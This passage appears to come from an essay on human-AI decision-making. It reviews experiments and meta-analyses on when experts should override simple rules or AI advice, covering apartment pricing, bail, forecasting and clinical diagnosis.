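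People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its output. Short rules are also easier to apply. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), the 1,000 participants made more mistakes in working through a model by hand when it required more operations.

But seeing the short formula did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, they strayed from its predictions about as far as other people strayed from those of a hidden formula that used eight facts. The formula was more accurate than the participants, so on average they would have done better to copy it. Still, participants with a formula did much better than those without one. Among the groups given a formula, the one that saw all eight weights was the least accurate.

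The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much because a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the formula priced it at $1,190,000. Here too, people who saw the formula's weights made larger errors than people who used it as a black box, and people with no formula made the smallest errors. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices divided by ten, gave almost the same results.

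### Why visible working can hide an error

Part of the explanation may be that people stay close to the first number they think of. Participants who could see the formula worked out its high price before giving their own estimate. Those with a black box wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced every apartment before they saw the formula or its predictions. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the two bad predictions.

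The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the step of guessing the formula's output. People who saw the weights still corrected the bad predictions less, so guessing cannot fully explain the difference. But the difference essentially disappeared when participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

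The researchers call this information overload, which seems a strong term for a formula with two inputs. Another possibility is that people are reassured when the arithmetic is correct and feel that they have checked the answer too. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either could lead a judge to add up the points for age and missed court dates carefully but forget to ask about a plane ticket.

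The researchers designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the formula's visible weights that it overvalued bathrooms, a fault that would have been harder to find in a black box. Transparency may therefore be more useful for finding faults in advance than for deciding individual cases. The results might differ for experts, since an estate agent would probably notice a third bathroom at once.

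### Algorithms that people may adjust

People often give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. The hospital in Ann Arbor did this with its formula for diagnosing psychosis. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept a flawed algorithm if they could change its answers a little.

In one study, 288 people at a university laboratory forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They could stake a cash bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

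In a second study, with 816 people recruited online, more people chose the model when they could adjust its output, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not change its output, 71% of those who could change it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5 and 68% of those limited to 2.

A third study, with 818 people online, compared limited and unlimited adjustment. People who could change forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were as satisfied as people who could change them freely. In a second round, participants chose their own method:

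| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People who chose different methods may also have differed in ability. But Dietvorst and colleagues randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

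Small adjustments left the model about as accurate as before, so the benefit came from getting people to use it at all. The adjustments had little room to improve accuracy because participants saw only the facts the model already used. Adjustments might help more when a judge knows something the model leaves out.

None of the three studies tested professional forecasters, who may be harder to persuade. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people who made forecasts for a living relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

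These studies suggest that an institution can give its staff much less freedom to override a rule than the judges in Virginia and Kentucky had, and still keep their goodwill. But a limit on the size of an adjustment would block the most valuable overrides. If a judge could move the two-factor bail score by only one point, a 60-year-old with a clean record and a one-way ticket abroad would go from 0 to 1 and still be released.

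A limit on the number of overrides would avoid that problem, and participants liked it almost as much. But a judge who had used up the month's overrides could not make an exception for the next defendant, however good the reason. It would be fairer to limit adjustments based on impressions and allow a complete override for a specific fact that someone can check.

### When people and AI decide better together

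Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and people did with the system's help.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate, because there were signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published.

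When people were more accurate than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments with online workers, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer.

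The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better in tasks such as writing, though the average gain there was not statistically significant. Explaining the AI's answer made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant, although the experiments included doctors, students and online workers.

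Some of the meta-analysis's findings should carry over to simple rules. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a judge does with a bail score. For predictions such as reoffending, the formula is usually at least as accurate as the expert, so the findings give reason to expect that letting experts override it freely will make decisions worse.

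Vaccaro and colleagues searched only for studies that mentioned AI or machine learning, so they left out most research on checklists. They also found that results varied with the type of AI. Users can see which factors a short rule ignores, but the apartment experiments suggest that this helps little unless something prompts them to check for them.

In nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to count as evidence. The seizure score also divides the task this way, with the neurologist reading the patterns and the score combining them.

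### Which overrides help

Suppose a rule classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone classifies 70 correctly. They are both right about 60 patients and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 30, of whom the rule classifies 20 correctly and the doctor 10.

If the doctor sees the rule's answer and makes the final decision, the number of correct decisions is

80 + right overrides − wrong overrides

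The result depends on how the doctor handles the 30 disagreements:

| What the doctor does | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always overrides | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Overrides only for a specific, checkable fact | 6 | 1 | 85 |

The doctor has the same 10 correct answers in every row. They are useful only if the doctor can tell them apart from the 20 wrong ones.

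Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the expert never changes an answer that the expert and the rule agree on. When the rule is more accurate than the expert, the two together beat either one alone if and only if more than half of the expert's overrides are right. This is in effect the count of exceptions that Meehl asked for, with a minimum success rate added. When the expert is more accurate, the condition is instead that the expert is usually right to give way to the rule.

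The condition counts all errors equally. If a missed fracture is much worse than a needless X-ray, errors have to be weighted by severity, and letting a doctor override the rule may be worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters, even if most of the overrides are wrong.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, define what an extra fact is worth to someone who already has a recommendation:

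value of a fact = payoff of the best decision with the recommendation and the fact − payoff of the best decision with the recommendation alone

By this measure, a fact that improves a forecast can be worthless. Suppose a court treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and 20 of 100 defendants with the same score will miss court. Releasing everyone leads to 20 mistakes. Now suppose 40 of the 100 seem nervous, and 12 of those 40 will miss court. That is 30% of the nervous defendants, compared with 13% of the rest. Releasing everyone is still the best decision, so knowing who seems nervous prevents no mistakes.

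Suppose instead that the judge learns that five of the 100 have one-way tickets abroad, and that four of these five will miss court. Holding all five prevents four mistakes and causes one, so the total falls from 20 to 17. This is why a "broken leg", a highly predictive fact like the tickets, justifies overriding the rule, while an impression usually doesn't.

Guo and colleagues trained a language model to pick out facts in a written report that add value to an existing recommendation. They report that this improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. The two doctors who assessed the medical version gave interviews but were not tested for accuracy. The approach seems promising for rules as well, because it shows the expert what the recommendation missed instead of how it works.

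### When the expert doesn't know how good the rule is

An expert who knows exactly how accurate a rule is can benefit from any new information it provides. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that this becomes much harder when the expert is unsure. They ask when an expert can give an AI's forecasts some weight and be certain of doing better than by ignoring them. In their basic model, the condition is

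*γ* < *δ* × *e*

Here *δ* is the smallest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) that the expert considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth. The term *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the expert's errors and the AI's, and *e* is the share of the variation in the expert's forecasts that is error. If *δ* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.3, *γ* has to be below 0.12.

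The condition always holds if the AI is known to be at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated to the expert's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If both make the same mistakes, a gain is guaranteed only if the AI is much better or the expert much worse. When Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models, the errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might miss reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

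A rule based on the same few facts that experts use is likely to share their mistakes. The simplest remedy is to publish how often the rule has been right for each score, so that experts don't have to guess its accuracy.

### Seven tests with clinicians

Campagner and colleagues also re-analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of overrides that were right. An override here means the clinician kept a diagnosis the AI disagreed with.

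| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

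The clinicians and the AI did better together in the last three studies, where clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, fewer than half of the overrides were right. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis, and the participants here were medical professionals judging cases in their own field. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and none used a simple rule.

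In the four failures, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own wrong answers, not through automation bias. Those who were wrong at first kept their answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. Those who were right at first switched to the AI's answer in only 14% of the cases where it was wrong. Campagner and colleagues describe these failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite.

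The order of the steps may have contributed, because people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. In the apartment experiments, however, giving their own estimate first seemed to help people notice the formula's mistakes. An institution may therefore have to choose whether it wants experts to catch more of the rule's errors or accept more of its corrections.

Combining human and AI judgement is not always worthwhile, even when the combination outperforms both. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that showing such complementarity does not establish how large the gain is or how much time the combination takes, and that an average gain can hide a loss for some groups. Nobody can measure complementarity until the true outcomes are known, which is a serious problem for courts,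 where many outcomes stay unknown because of selective labels.

### Consulting a rule or learning it

An institution can teach an expert the rule instead of giving the expert its answer in each case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found by accident that people learn a simple formula easily. In a pilot study, participants priced each apartment before seeing the formula's prediction for it. Those who could see the formula, which used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, soon made first guesses closer to its predictions than other participants did, apparently because they remembered how much each bathroom and square foot added to the price.

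An expert who has learned a rule can use it anywhere, which is useful at a checkpoint or in a busy emergency department. But experts forget rules, as the survey of Canadian doctors showed for the ankle rules, and they apply what they remember inconsistently. If an expert applies the rule only from memory, its recommendation isn't recorded separately from the expert's decision, so nobody can count how often the expert overrides it.

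Learning the rule can also make the expert less useful as a check on it. Suppose training raises the doctor in the example above from 70 correct answers to 78, but the doctor is now right about only three of the 20 patients whom the rule gets wrong, instead of 10. The best possible result for doctor and rule together then falls from 90 to 83. Training on the rule therefore suits experts who will work without it, while those who will see its answer may gain more from learning what it leaves out.

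People also need to learn when a rule is reliable, and most experiments give them little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants were told which answers were correct in only ten of the 74 papers.

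When people received explanations without feedback, person and rule together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. An effect of feedback is plausible, though, because people need to see outcomes to learn whether a rule's answers tend to be right, even when an explanation shows how it reached them.

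If experts need feedback to benefit from seeing a rule's logic, doctors should gain more from a transparent rule than judges do, because doctors soon learn whether an ankle was broken. A court could narrow the gap by regularly sending judges figures on outcomes for the people they released despite a high risk score.

Single-session experiments also cannot test Recht's fear that experts will lose their skill. The risk probably depends on how much of the expert's work the rule replaces. Doctors who use the ankle rules or the seizure score still examine the ankle or read the EEG, so they lose practice only at weighing the findings.

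The ability to recognise an exception seems more likely to decline, because an expert who almost always follows the rule rarely has to look for one. A hospital could test for this by withholding the rule's answer in a random sample of cases until the doctor has recorded a judgement. This would keep doctors in practice, and their accuracy in those cases from year to year would show whether they were getting worse.
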